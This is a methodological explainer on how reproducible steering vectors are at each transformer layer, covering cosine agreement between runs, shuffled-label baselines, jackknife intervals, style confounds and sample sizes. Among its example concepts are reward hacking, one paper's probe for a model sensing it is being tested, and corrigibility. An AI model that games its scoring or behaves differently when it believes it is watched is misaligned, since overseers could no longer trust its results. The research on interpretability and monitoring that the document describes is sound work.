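# How reproducible steering vectors are at each layer of a transformer, and how much agreement between runs to require

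## Steering vectors, layers and the kinds of repeated run

A steering vector is a direction in a language model's internal activity that researchers take to stand for a concept, such as honesty or refusal. Adding the vector to that activity while the model writes makes the concept more present in the text, and subtracting it makes the concept less present. Researchers get the vector from examples or by training, and different examples or a different random seed might have given a different direction. The less the direction would have changed, the more reproducible the vector is, and this can differ from one layer of the model to the next. Most steering work uses layers near the middle, because steering tends to work best there. Showing that the vectors are also most reproducible there would take separate evidence.

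### The residual stream and the angle between two vectors

A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, handles text as tokens (words or pieces of words). It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) called the embedding, and passes that vector through a stack of blocks. Each block has an attention layer, which moves information between tokens, and a small neural network that works on each token separately. Both add their output to the vector rather than replacing it, so at any depth the vector is the embedding plus everything the earlier blocks have added. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running total the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*.

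"Layer" will mean one such block, and the activations at a layer are the residual-stream vectors just after it, one for each token. Each vector has hundreds of coordinates in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. Models also differ in their number of layers, so it is safer to compare them by depth as a fraction of the whole than by layer number. For example, *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) points out that layer 24 is 86% of the way through Qwen2.5-7B but 71% of the way through Ministral-3-8B.

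The usual measure of whether two vectors point the same way is cosine similarity, the dot product divided by the two lengths:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The vector u = (3, 4) has length 5. Its dot product with (4, 3), which also has length 5, is 12 + 12 = 24, so their cosine is 24/25 = 0.96, an angle of about 16 degrees. The cosine of u with (6, 8), which is twice as long but points the same way, is 1. It is 0 with (−4, 3), which is at a right angle to u, and −1 with (−3, −4), which points the opposite way. Cosine doesn't depend on length, which suits steering vectors because the user sets their strength separately. Unlike in two dimensions, two directions picked at random in a space of 4,096 dimensions almost always have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero. A cosine of 0.4 there is therefore very unlikely if the directions are random, even though the two vectors are still about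 66 degrees apart.

A concept's steering vector varies from layer to layer. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli et al., 2023) compared vectors for the same behaviour across the layers of Llama 2 and found that their directions were similar in neighbouring layers and less similar in distant ones. For image models, *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut et al., 2024) argues that concept vectors from two layers cannot in general have the same downstream effect. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* therefore computes cosines within each layer and then averages them, because averaging the vectors across layers first would mix vectors that are nearly orthogonal. Vectors from repeated runs should likewise be compared at the same layer.

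### One extraction, step by step

The simplest way to compute a steering vector is to take the mean activation on texts that express a concept and subtract the mean activation on texts that express its opposite. The result is called a difference-in-means vector. Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) applied this method to 1,036 concepts in *From Stories to Features*, and their procedure is a good worked example.

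They start by naming both the concept and its opposite, because changing the opposite changes the resulting direction. One of their pairs contrasts genuine goal pursuit with reward hacking, where one agent works toward the intended objective and another exploits the scoring to get credit without achieving it. A language model receives this description, invents a shared setup, and writes two stories from it, one for each side. Combining five languages, ten genres, ten setups and two story-writing models gives 1,000 stories per side.

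The next choice is which token positions to use. The model under study processes every story, and the researchers record its residual stream at each layer. They drop the first 50 tokens, presumably because the opening barely shows which way the story will go, and average over the rest to get one vector per story. Panickssery and colleagues instead used pairs of multiple-choice texts that differed only in the final answer letter, A or B, and took the activation at that letter alone. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, randomised which letter went with which behaviour, because otherwise the vector might encode only the difference between "A" and "B".

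Then the researchers average over the stories on each side and subtract:

v(layer) = mean over concept stories − mean over opposite stories

Anything the two sides share, such as plot, cast, language or genre, contributes equally to both means and cancels. The quirks of individual stories do not cancel exactly, and what remains of them is the part of the vector that would change with different stories.

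To steer, Scherbakov and colleagues rescale the vector to length 1, multiply it by the typical length of the residual stream at that layer and by a strength α, and add the result at every position of the model's answer:

h → h + α · (typical length at the layer) · v/‖v‖

With α = 0.5, the added vector is half as long as a typical activation. The vector is rescaled because residual stream activations generally grow longer with depth, so a push of fixed size would be large relative to the activations in early layers and small in late ones. In one example, a user asks Qwen3-8B why it is better than its rivals. When steered at layer 25 toward intellectual honesty about limits, the model offers to describe its capabilities and limitations. With the sign reversed, toward overclaiming, it boasts of having won prestigious awards.

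### Principal components and classifiers

Instead of averaging, *Representation Engineering* (2023) mostly applies principal component analysis (PCA) to the differences within contrast pairs. PCA finds the direction along which a set of points varies most. If every difference points from the opposite toward the concept, their mean is the direction we want, but PCA normally subtracts the mean first. *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025) gives each difference a random sign, so that the shift between the two sides shows up as variance. Even then, the first component lies near the concept only if the shift is large compared with the strongest unrelated variation. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (Im and Li, 2025) shows a case where the positive and negative examples differ along a direction almost perpendicular to the one PCA picked. On its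 test of corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), steering with the difference in means reached 90% accuracy, against 68% for PCA on the differences. The sign of a principal component is also arbitrary, so two runs can return v and −v, which have a cosine of −1 but lie on the same axis. The signs therefore have to be matched before the runs are compared.

The other method is to train a linear classifier. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) did this for image models in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. They trained the classifier to separate activations on examples of a concept from activations on random examples, and called the vector perpendicular to its boundary the concept activation vector. Im and Li show that when such training starts near zero, the first step points close to the difference in means, but later steps can move away from that direction, particularly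 with few examples. Kim and colleagues also found that even a randomly chosen set of images produces a vector. They therefore repeated the training, typically 500 times with new random counterexamples, and accepted a concept only if its influence on the model's classifications was consistent. This early reproducibility test measures an effect of the vectors but not the angle between them.

### Four things that go by the name of a repeated run

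Papers use "run" and "seed" loosely, and the words cover at least four procedures with different meanings.

| Repeated run | What varies | What stays fixed | Shared coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1) Re-extraction | The examples | Model weights, layer, extraction recipe | Yes |
| (2) Training an optimised vector again | The random seed, hence the starting vector and the order of the data | Model weights, layer, training data, objective | Yes |
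| (3) Fine-tuning the same starting model again | The fine-tuning seed, hence the final weights | Starting weights, fine-tuning data, extraction examples and recipe | Yes, by inheritance |
| (4) Training a model from scratch again | The initial weights and data order, hence all final weights | Architecture, training data, extraction examples and recipe | No |

Re-extraction takes the least compute of the repeated runs because the model stays frozen and the researcher only draws new examples and computes the vector again. Agreement between runs depends partly on whether they share examples. Scherbakov and colleagues split their stories into sets with no story in common. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) instead compares vectors from subsets with a reference vector from the full 500 pairs. This is a reasonable way to track how a vector settles as the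 sample grows, but each subset shares data with the reference, so their cosine must reach 1 when the subset includes all 500 pairs.

Runs with different seeds can be re-extractions from the same model. *CircuitSteer* (2026) builds steering vectors from the features of a sparse autoencoder (an auxiliary network that splits activations into many candidate features) and checks their stability across two seeds on Gemma-2-2B. The seeds determine which contrast examples are used to compute the vectors. Averaged over layers, the cosines were about 0.90 for toxicity and 0.97 for sycophancy. These cosines measure how stable the vectors are when the examples change, but not when the model is retrained.

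A difference in means involves no randomness once the examples and the model are fixed. Repeating the computation on the same stories gives the same vector, apart from rounding, so a cosine of 1 between these runs only checks the software. A claim that a vector is "stable over five seeds" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the seed controlled.

Gradient descent trains an optimised vector to lower a loss or raise a reward, and the seed sets the starting point and the order of the examples. Two runs on the same data can therefore produce different vectors, at least if several directions serve the objective about equally well. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) argue in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* that such directions exist. When steering is weak, a vector v applied at strength α changes the output by roughly αJv, where J is the matrix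 of sensitivities of the output to the activations, so adding any vector w with Jw = 0 to v makes no difference. But J depends on the prompt, and a direction that has no effect on one prompt may well have an effect on another. Their experiments don't settle the question either, because they tested averaged and PCA vectors rather than optimised ones. By their criterion, even two sentiment vectors with a cosine of −0.54 counted as equivalent, which may only mean that neither changed the output much. The possibility that runs will differ is still a good reason to train an optimised vector more than once.

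Repeating the fine-tuning also changes the model itself. Two copies of the same starting model go through the same further training with different seeds, and the researcher then extracts a vector from each copy. Both extractions should use the same examples so that variation from re-extraction doesn't mix with variation from fine-tuning. A plain cosine still makes sense because both copies inherit their coordinates from the same starting weights. Panickssery and colleagues provide some support for this by taking cosines between vectors from the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B. The similarity fell with depth apart from a peak between layers 7 and 15, and base-model vectors also steered the chat model, most clearly at layers 10 to 15. This compares a fine-tuned model with its parent rather than with a sibling fine-tune, but the coordinates evidently survived a good deal of training, though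 they may not always do so.

Models trained independently from scratch need not share the same axes. Elhage and colleagues point out that the residual stream has no privileged basis, meaning that rotating it and every matrix connected to it in the same way leaves the model's behavior unchanged. Suppose one model has the concept at (3, 4) and a second model is the same network rotated by 90 degrees. The second model's vector is (−4, 3), so the cosine between the two vectors is 0 even though the models behave identically. A low cosine between independently trained models may therefore reflect only a different choice of axes.

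In practice the axes are not wholly arbitrary. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, from Anthropic, finds that individual coordinates have special significance in trained transformers and tentatively attributes this to the Adam optimiser, the algorithm that updates the weights in training. But coordinate 7 in one model need not correspond to coordinate 7 in another, so comparisons across such models need a measure that ignores rotation. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) uses one such measure on the residual streams of retrained transformers, checking whether prompts with similar representations in one model also have similar representations in the other.

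### With one vector in hand

In the usual, simpler case, someone has a vector from one run at one layer and needs to know what to check before using it.

Which kind of repeated run matters depends on what will change before the vector is used. If the model stays frozen, the relevant check for a vector computed by averaging is to extract it again at the layer in question, and for an optimised vector it is to train it again with other seeds. If the developer will fine-tune the model again and keep the old vector, even perfect agreement between re-extractions on the current weights does not show that the vector will still work.

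Good performance is a poor substitute for these checks. With only 8 stories per side, the vectors of Scherbakov and colleagues correctly ranked 81 to 93% of pairs of unseen stories, one from each side, depending on the model. Yet two such vectors from independent samples had a cosine of only 0.39 to 0.47, which means they were more than 60 degrees apart. An average steering effect can also hide differences between inputs. Tan and colleagues found that the effect varied widely from input to input, and in several of their 40 datasets the vector pushed almost half of the inputs the wrong way.

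A reproducible direction may also be the wrong one. Nicolson and colleagues describe concept vectors that mix concepts, such as "striped" with "red". If most of the striped examples in a collection are red, every new sample from it will produce the same mixture, and the runs will agree very closely.

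## How to measure agreement between runs at each layer

Run-to-run agreement, written c, is the mean cosine similarity between vectors for the same concept and layer from different runs. With a frozen model, each run extracts the vector again from different data. The researcher splits a collection of contrast pairs (each a text that expresses the concept and a text that expresses its opposite) into separate sets, computes a vector from each set at every layer, and compares the vectors layer by layer. The model processes each text only once and the rest is arithmetic on stored activations, so measuring c at every layer takes hardly more compute than measuring it at one.

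### The procedure

1. Fix the prompt format, the token positions and the numbering of the layers, and write them down.
2. Divide the pairs at random into four sets that have no pair in common. Keep each text in the same set as its opposite, and keep pairs about the same topic together.
3. Run the model on every text. At each layer, subtract the activation for the opposite from the activation for the concept text, which gives one difference per pair.
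4. Average the differences within each set to get four vectors per layer.
5. Compute the cosine between every two of the four vectors at the same layer. There are six such cosines.
6. Average the six cosines to get c for that layer.
7. Plot c against depth to get the layer profile, with an interval and a null baseline at each layer.

The settings in step 1 can change the profile considerably. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (Said, Oguntade and colleagues, 2026) measured agreement for sentiment, using pairs of messages about the same topic, one pleased and one annoyed. For English messages in the E2B version of Gemma 4, agreement was 0.852 at layer 25 using the activation at the last token, and 0.723 at layer 12 using the average over all tokens. The layer was selected separately for each token setting, so the setting affected both which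 layer looked best and how high the agreement was.

Layer numbers are ambiguous too. Said and colleagues count the embedding as layer 0, so layer 12 is the output of the twelfth block. Other code numbers the first block 0, which shifts the whole profile by one layer. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) reads the residual stream partway through each block, at the input to the MLP.

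Small differences in code matter as well. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, rebuilt a published measurement in twelve ways, all consistent with the published description. The versions differed in details such as whether the average included the beginning-of-text token and how the prompt file encoded line breaks. These choices accounted for 27.5% of the variance in the score, roughly ten times the share due to the model. The score measured classification rather than agreement between runs, but the vectors came from the same kind of averaging.

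The runs being compared also have to use the same extraction method. In *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), difference-in-means vectors from two halves of the data had a cosine of 0.82. A regularised regression on the same halves gave directions with a cosine of 0.29, although they separated unseen examples about equally well. Said and colleagues likewise found higher agreement for differences in means than for classifier weights in all 23 combinations they could compare, though they chose the layers to suit the differences in means.

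Step 2 keeps the two texts of a pair together because their shared content cancels only if both are in the same set. Suppose the concept story about a lighthouse goes into set 1 and its opposite into set 2. The lighthouse content then adds a component to the first vector and subtracts it from the second, which lowers their cosine for a reason unrelated to the concept. Splitting a topic between the sets can instead raise the cosine. If four pairs concern the same late delivery and two go into each set, both vectors pick up whatever is peculiar to complaints about deliveries. Said and colleagues therefore assigned whole topics to one set or the other. The people who wrote their messages had each covered a separate block of topics, so the splits could not show how much the vectors depended on the writer. Splitting by writer as well is worthwhile where the data allow it.

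### The pairwise formula

Scherbakov and colleagues divided the stories for each concept into four disjoint sets of 250 matched pairs. If v₁ to v₄ are the vectors from the four sets at one layer, their measure is

c = (1/6) · Σ cos(vᵢ, vⱼ), summed over the six pairs with i < j

With m sets there are m(m − 1)/2 pairs, and the sum is divided by that number instead.

Nicolson and colleagues had earlier used a closely related formula for image models. They trained 30 concept activation vectors for each concept, each with a different random set of counterexamples, and averaged the cosines over all combinations with different random sets:

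mean cosine = Σᵣ Σₛ≠ᵣ cos(vᵣ, vₛ) / (R(R − 1)), with R = 30

For a single concept this gives the same average, because it counts every pair twice and divides by twice the number of pairs. The condition s ≠ r leaves out the cosine of each vector with itself, which is always 1. If four runs had an agreement of 0.5, including these cosines would raise the figure to 0.625. Nicolson and colleagues also used the formula to compare different concepts. There the condition also leaves out pairs of classifiers trained against the same random images, which would resemble each other for that reason alone.

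Their 30 vectors all share the same positive examples, however. The average therefore measures how much the vector depends on the choice of counterexamples, and a new set of striped images might have moved all 30 vectors together. (Anyone copying the formula should also know that the published definition of the cosine has a plus sign between the two lengths where a product belongs. Nicolson and colleagues work with unit vectors and plain dot products, so their own results don't suffer, but code that followed the printed version would return half the true cosine for unit vectors.)

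Some other designs also reuse examples across runs, which raises the cosine. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) resamples 32 training pairs with replacement and compares each resulting direction with the one from all 32, and *CircuitSteer* draws its examples for both seeds from fixed pools. The figures from both papers are therefore not directly comparable with c from disjoint sets.

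When there are too few pairs for four sets, a good alternative is to split them in half at random many times and average the results. Said and colleagues divided fifteen topics into groups of seven and eight, computed the cosine between the two groups' vectors, and repeated this for 100 random divisions. Averaging makes the result less dependent on any single split. But all 100 divisions reuse the same 60 pairs, so they provide much less information about the uncertainty than 100 independent measurements would.

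### Averaging cosines or averaging vectors

Averaging vectors before comparing them changes the measured agreement. Suppose four vectors of length 1 have a cosine of 0.5 between every pair, so that c = 0.5. If we compare the average of runs 1 and 2 with the average of runs 3 and 4, the cosine is 0.67, because averaging two runs removes some of their noise. If we compare each run with the average of all four, the cosine is 0.79, which is higher still because each run is also part of the average it is compared with.

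The mean of the pairwise cosines is the right choice for c because it estimates how similar two vectors would be if each came from a set of this size. Reports of c should therefore always include the number of pairs per set. The final vector will normally come from all the data and will be more reproducible than the vectors from the four quarters. Said and colleagues estimate the agreement for a sample twice as large with a correction from psychological testing, 2c/(1 + c), which turns 0.5 into the 0.67 above. They warn that its assumptions may not hold for activations.

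The same reasoning applies to a measure in *Language-Switching Triggers*. The paper computes a difference for each of 30 English–French sentence pairs and averages the cosines among these differences at each layer, so in effect every run has one example. A low positive value is compatible with a very stable average, although the paper takes a value near zero to mean that the averaged direction is not stable. If single differences of similar length have a mean cosine of 0.1, two averages over 100 fresh pairs each should have a cosine of about 0.92.

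Agreement within a concept also helps in judging whether two concepts differ. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) compares a direction for penalties on false negatives with one for penalties on false positives. It first splits the patients into halves and measures how well the halves agree on each direction. It then compares the cosine between the two directions with those figures rather than with 1. If the halves agree on a single concept with a cosine of only 0.8, a cosine of 0.75 between two concepts is weak evidence that they differ.

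### Signed or absolute cosine

The sign of a difference-in-means vector is meaningful because the researcher chose which mean to subtract from the other, so the signed cosine is the right measure of agreement. In *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026) computed vectors meant to make a model acknowledge hints in its prompt. In Gemma-3 4B, the vectors for two kinds of hint had a cosine of −0.84. Adding one of them is therefore close to subtracting the other, but an absolute cosine would have recorded strong agreement. These were different vectors at different layers rather than repeated runs, but an absolute cosine could hide a sign reversal between runs in the same way.

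The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, so a cosine of −0.81 between two runs may hide a stable axis. If one of four runs is reversed and every cosine has magnitude 0.81, three of the six cosines are negative and c is 0.

The remedy is to set the sign of each vector before comparing runs, using only that run's own examples, and to reverse the vector if the concept texts score lower along it than their opposites do. The signed cosine is then meaningful again, so a cosine that is still −0.81 shows a real disagreement between the runs about the concept's direction. Reversing vectors just to make their cosines positive would be a mistake, because unrelated vectors would then also appear to agree.

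An absolute cosine does make sense when the user needs only the axis. *From Behavior to Mechanism* removes a direction from the residual stream instead of adding it:

h → h − (h · v̂) v̂

where v̂ is the vector rescaled to length 1. Since v̂ occurs twice, reversing it changes nothing. *Invariant Atoms* (2026) also uses absolute cosines when it matches sets of learned directions across five seeds. The baseline has to change along with the measure, though. Signed cosines between random directions average zero, while absolute ones average about 0.8/√d in d dimensions. Matching each direction with its best partner raises the baseline further, and in *Invariant Atoms* the alignment with random directions was 0.045 to 0.065.

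### A null baseline

Some agreement between runs arises by chance, and the simplest way to estimate how much is to compare random directions. The squared cosines between a unit vector and the d coordinate axes add up to 1, so they average 1/d. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) notes that the squared cosine between a random direction and any fixed one has the same average. A chance cosine is therefore typically 1/√d in size, or about 0.016 for d = 4,096. Nguyen and colleagues used this baseline and treated any cosine beyond 0.05 as more than three standard deviations from chance.

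This is too lenient for steering vectors, because the noise in activations doesn't spread evenly over all dimensions. It is concentrated in the directions along which texts differ most. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances of the pair differences along their principal axes, the effective number of dimensions is

d_eff = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

and the spread of chance cosines is about 1/√d_eff. With 100 effective dimensions it is 0.1, six times the figure for random directions in 4,096 dimensions. If a single direction had half of the variance and the rest were spread thinly, d_eff would be about 4 and chance cosines of 0.5 would be common.

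The chance level is easier to measure than to calculate. For each pair, a coin toss decides whether to swap the labels "concept" and "opposite". A swap reverses the sign of that pair's difference. The four vectors, the six cosines and their mean are then computed as before. A thousand repetitions give the null baseline for that layer, and c should lie above its 95th percentile. The texts, model, token positions and recipe stay the same, so the baseline reflects the actual shape of the noise. Noël used such sign flips to check classification scores, and points out that shuffling labels across pairs would test a different estimator from the published one. Directions with shuffled labels reached between 70% and 116% of the published scores Noël examined, so a score that looked substantial could reflect little or nothing about the concept.

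The shuffled baseline is somewhat too strict when the concept is strong. After shuffling, each difference still contains the concept with a plus or minus sign, which widens the spread of chance cosines. Researchers who report only the best of 32 layers should also take the highest value across layers in each shuffle, because the maximum of many chance values is larger than a typical one.

Reporting agreement as a multiple of the random-direction level is also unwise, because the multiple depends on the model's width. A cosine of 0.5 is 32 times 1/√d in a model with 4,096 dimensions and 64 times in one with 16,384, though the vectors agree equally well. *Geometric Evolution Maps* had a similar problem when it compared removing a concept direction with removing random ones. The ratio roughly doubled whenever the width of the model doubled, "for arithmetic reasons alone".

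### An interval from a few runs

The six pairwise cosines from four runs are not independent, because each run enters three of them. One run with an unusual set of texts therefore lowers half of the cosines at once. A confidence interval computed by dividing their standard deviation by √6, as if they were independent, is usually too narrow.

Leaving out one run at a time, a method called the jackknife, takes this into account. Let c₋ᵢ be the mean of the cosines that don't involve run i. With m runs, the standard error is

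SE = √[ ((m − 1)/m) · Σ (c₋ᵢ − c)² ]

and the 95% interval is c ± t · SE, where t comes from Student's distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom. For four runs t is 3.18, and the resulting intervals are wide and rather crude.

Said and colleagues left out one topic at a time instead. With fifteen topics, t falls to about 2.14 and the standard error is estimated more precisely. When they tested the method on artificial data, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true value in 93.3% to 99.7% of cases. Someone with four sets can do the same by removing each topic in turn from the set that contains it and recomputing c. In both versions, the intervals hold the layer fixed and assume that new topics would be of the same kind, so they don't allow for new authors or a different choice of layer.

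### A worked example

Suppose a model has 32 layers and 4,096 dimensions, and four disjoint sets of pairs give these (invented) results:

| Layer | Cosines for runs 1–2, 1–3, 1–4, 2–3, 2–4, 3–4 | c | 95% interval | 95th percentile with shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.31, 0.22, 0.05, 0.35, 0.10, 0.05 | 0.18 | −0.20 to 0.56 | 0.19 |
| 16 | 0.78, 0.81, 0.74, 0.84, 0.77, 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.69 to 0.89 | 0.07 |
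| 28 | 0.82, 0.84, 0.46, 0.86, 0.50, 0.48 | 0.66 | 0.09 to 1 | 0.08 |

At layer 16, the cosines without run 1 are 0.84, 0.77 and 0.80, with a mean of 0.803. Leaving out run 2, 3 or 4 instead gives means of 0.783, 0.763 and 0.810, respectively. The squared distances of these four means from their average, 0.79, add up to 0.00133, and three quarters of that is 0.001. The standard error is the square root of this, 0.032, and multiplying it by 3.18 gives a margin of 0.10.

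The choice of baseline changes the conclusion at layer 4, where the mean of the six pairwise cosines is 0.18. For random directions in 4,096 dimensions, this mean would rarely exceed 0.01, so 0.18 would look like overwhelming evidence of a shared direction. But with shuffled labels, the mean exceeds 0.19 one time in twenty, so there is no good evidence that the four vectors share anything beyond structure that the noise alone produces.

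Layer 28 has a lower mean cosine than layer 16, but its six cosines fall into two groups. The three between runs 1, 2 and 3 range from 0.82 to 0.86, and the three involving run 4 are all 0.50 or lower. Treating the six values as independent would give a standard error of 0.08, while the jackknife gives 0.18. The sensible next step is to read the texts in set 4.

We can't yet conclude that layer 16 is more reproducible than layer 28. The same four sets produced the vectors at both layers, so the best comparison leaves out the same run at both and takes the difference in agreement. This difference is 0.19, 0.19 and 0.17 when we leave out runs 1, 2 and 3, and −0.03 without run 4. The estimated difference is 0.13, with an interval from −0.38 to 0.64, which includes zero.

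The layer with the highest agreement can be just as uncertain in real data. Said and colleagues chose the layer on ten topics and measured agreement on the other fifteen, so that luck in the selection could not inflate the result, and repeated this for twenty divisions of the topics. With last-token activations, they selected four or five different layers for English, depending on the model, and six to thirteen for Yoruba, where agreement was much lower. A plot of agreement at every layer is safer to report than only the layer where it peaks.

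### High agreement from a few large coordinates

If one coordinate of the residual stream has far larger values than the rest, it can dominate the cosine similarity between two vectors. Suppose both vectors have the value 2 in one coordinate, the rest of each vector has length 1, and the cosine between those remaining parts is only 0.2. The overall cosine is (4 + 0.2)/(4 + 1) = 0.84.

The coordinate may be large in the difference only because it is noisy, with no consistent gap between the two sides. The four vectors then point along the same axis with random signs. All four signs match one time in eight, and c is close to 1 when they do. Shuffling the labels reveals this problem because it produces equally extreme values. The coordinate may instead respond to something that differs slightly but consistently between the two sides, such as punctuation. The signs then match every time, and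 c is well above the baseline.

Two checks are quick to run. The first is to compute how much of each vector's squared length lies in its few largest coordinates. In the example, a single coordinate holds 80%. The second is to recompute c without those coordinates, or after dividing every coordinate by its standard deviation on a fixed sample of ordinary text. It is better to choose the coordinates to remove from that sample than from the vectors under comparison. If c falls from 0.84 to 0.2, almost all the agreement came from one coordinate. That coordinate might still be related to the concept, but this would need separate evidence. The null baseline also needs to be recomputed on the altered vectors.

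### High agreement from a shared difference in style

Shuffled labels don't protect against a reproducible mixture like the red and striped one described above. Shuffling cancels a consistent difference in style just as it cancels the concept, so with the real labels both raise agreement above the baseline.

Text length is the clearest example. For Yoruba text in the model AfroLlama, averaging over tokens, Said and colleagues found an agreement of 0.943 at layer 2, higher than any result they finally reported. They also computed a length direction at each layer by averaging the two activations in each pair and contrasting the pairs with more words against those with fewer. At layer 2, the cosine between the sentiment and length directions was 0.997 in absolute value, so the supposed sentiment vector was almost purely a length vector. Removing the length direction would leave only about 8%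 of the sentiment vector's magnitude.

Said and colleagues therefore accepted only layers where this overlap was below 0.15. The limit is somewhat arbitrary. When they varied it between 0.10 and 0.25, the selected layer changed, or whether any layer was acceptable changed, for eight of their 24 combinations of model, language and token position. A researcher can also project the length direction out of every run's vector and measure the remaining agreement, or select pairs whose two texts have equal length. The same approach works for formality or any other measurable property of the texts.

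Some differences are harder to identify in advance, such as those tied to the exact wording of the prompts. Noël wanted a direction for a model's sense of being tested, and wrapped identical task texts in wording that either announced an evaluation or suggested ordinary use. Vectors from disjoint halves of the tasks had a cosine of 0.9995, but every pair contained the same change of wording. When Noël compared vectors from different wordings of the same contrast, the cosine was 0.3749. Only 27.3% of the variance in direction was common to all the wordings, so the near-perfect agreement between halves mostly reflected the particular sentences used.

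You can detect this by making the sets differ in the suspected property instead of mixing it evenly across them. Scherbakov and colleagues had two language models each write 500 stories per side. Vectors from random halves of the stories, which mix the two writers, agree almost perfectly at the layers they selected (0.994 to 0.995). Vectors from different writers' stories had a median cosine of only about 0.87. The sets are the same size in both comparisons, so the drop comes from the change of writer, not from a lack of examples.

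Prompt format needs the same separate check. Scherbakov and colleagues presented identical stories in five formats, and the vectors from different formats had mean cosines of roughly 0.90 to 0.98. The vectors that changed most were for concepts about how a response is produced or presented, such as verbosity and whether the model states its assumptions. How much a concept's vector changed between formats was almost unrelated to its agreement across story samples, with rank correlations no larger than 0.13 in any model. A high c in one format is therefore weak evidence that a vector will stay similar in another.

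## How many examples a reproducible direction needs

Run-to-run agreement is hard to interpret without the number of examples used, because the same concept, model and layer can give an agreement of 0.4 with a handful of stories and 0.99 with hundreds. A simple model of the noise gives an estimate, based on the agreement in a small pilot, of how many pairs would be needed to reach 0.90 or 0.95. The model fits the largest published set of convergence measurements well.

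### A model of the noise

Every contrast pair gives one activation difference, Δ. One part of it is the mean difference μ, which is what an unlimited supply of such pairs would average out to. The rest is noise, ε, that belongs to the individual pair, such as a storm that occurs in only one of its two stories:

Δ = μ + ε

The noise ratio κ compares the sizes of the two parts:

κ = (average of ‖ε‖²) / ‖μ‖²

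The average of ‖ε‖² is the variance of the differences, summed over all coordinates. With κ = 9, the noise in a typical pair is three times as long as the difference the researcher wants.

Averaging n pairs keeps μ and divides the variance of the noise by n. The remaining noise is nearly perpendicular to μ, so by Pythagoras the averaged vector v has

‖v‖² ≈ ‖μ‖² + κ‖μ‖²/n = ‖μ‖² (1 + κ/n)

A second vector from n other pairs has about the same length. Its noise is nearly perpendicular both to μ and to the noise in the first vector, so the dot product of the two vectors is about ‖μ‖². Dividing by the two lengths gives the expected agreement:

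c ≈ 1 / (1 + κ/n)

With κ = 9, nine pairs per run give an agreement of 0.5, and 81 pairs give 0.9.

The cosine between one run's vector and μ is √c, which is larger than c because only one of the two vectors is noisy. If two runs have a cosine of 0.81 with each other, each has a cosine of about 0.9 with the true mean direction. "True" here only means the average over the population the examples came from.

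Solving for n gives the sample size:

n = κc / (1 − c)

| κ | Pairs for c = 0.80 | c = 0.90 | c = 0.95 | c = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12 | 27 | 57 | 297 |
| 10 | 40 | 90 | 190 | 990 |
| 30 | 120 | 270 | 570 | 2,970 |
| 100 | 400 | 900 | 1,900 | 9,900 |

These are pairs per run, so a researcher who wants to measure the agreement as well needs at least twice as many.

The derivation assumes that the noise is spread over many dimensions. Two independent noise vectors are only nearly perpendicular, and their cosine typically differs from zero by about 1/√d_eff, where d_eff is the effective number of dimensions. If κ = 9 and each run uses nine pairs, noise makes up half of each vector's squared length. With 100 effective dimensions, single cosines between runs scatter around 0.5 by about 0.05. With four effective dimensions, they scatter by about 0.25, and the mean of the six cosines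 from four runs can be far from the formula's value of 0.5.

The pairs also have to be independent. Four pairs about one topic share some noise that averaging doesn't remove, so they count for fewer than four independent pairs.

The expression for ‖v‖² also implies that a vector from few examples is longer than one from many, because the leftover noise adds to its length. With κ = 9, averaging nine pairs gives a vector about 1.4 times as long as μ, and averaging 900 gives one almost exactly as long as μ. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found that the raw difference between positive and negative activations shrank as the sample grew, even though steering improved. For a persona called "Vegan", vectors from small datasets worked best at low steering strengths, while those from larger datasets kept improving as the strength rose. Length may explain some of this difference if the strength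 multiplied the raw vector.

### Estimating κ from a pilot

With one pair per run, the formula becomes ρ ≈ 1/(1 + κ), where ρ is the mean cosine between the differences from single pairs. Rearranging gives

κ ≈ (1 − ρ)/ρ

A researcher can run thirty pairs through the model, average the cosines between their differences at each layer, and compute κ from that average, ρ. If ρ = 0.1, then κ = 9, and an agreement of 0.95 needs 19 × 9 = 171 pairs. If ρ = 0.05, it needs 361. The differences should have similar lengths, because cosines weight every pair equally while the mean gives more weight to pairs with longer differences.

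The other route starts from measured agreement between two sets of n pairs:

κ ≈ n(1 − c)/c

Said and colleagues took the doubling correction, 2c/(1 + c), from psychological testing. It follows from the noise model, because substituting κ back into the formula for c with 2n pairs gives the same expression. Their warning that the correction's assumptions may fail for activations therefore applies to the noise model too.

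Their sentiment data show how widely κ can vary for one contrast. With about 30 pairs in each half and activations from the last token, agreement ranged over four models from 0.737 to 0.870 for English, from 0.589 to 0.762 for Hausa and from 0.101 to 0.399 for Yoruba. The implied κ is about 4 to 11 for English, 9 to 21 for Hausa and 45 to 270 for Yoruba. English would then need roughly 85 to 200 pairs for an agreement of 0.95, while Yoruba would need from 860 to about 5,000. (Said and colleagues don't report κ or these sample sizes. They come from putting the published agreement into the formula.)

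The data have four pairs per topic, so the independent units are the seven or eight topics in each half, not the pairs. The 200 pairs projected for English therefore mean about 50 topics with four pairs each, and 200 pairs on the original topics would not be enough.

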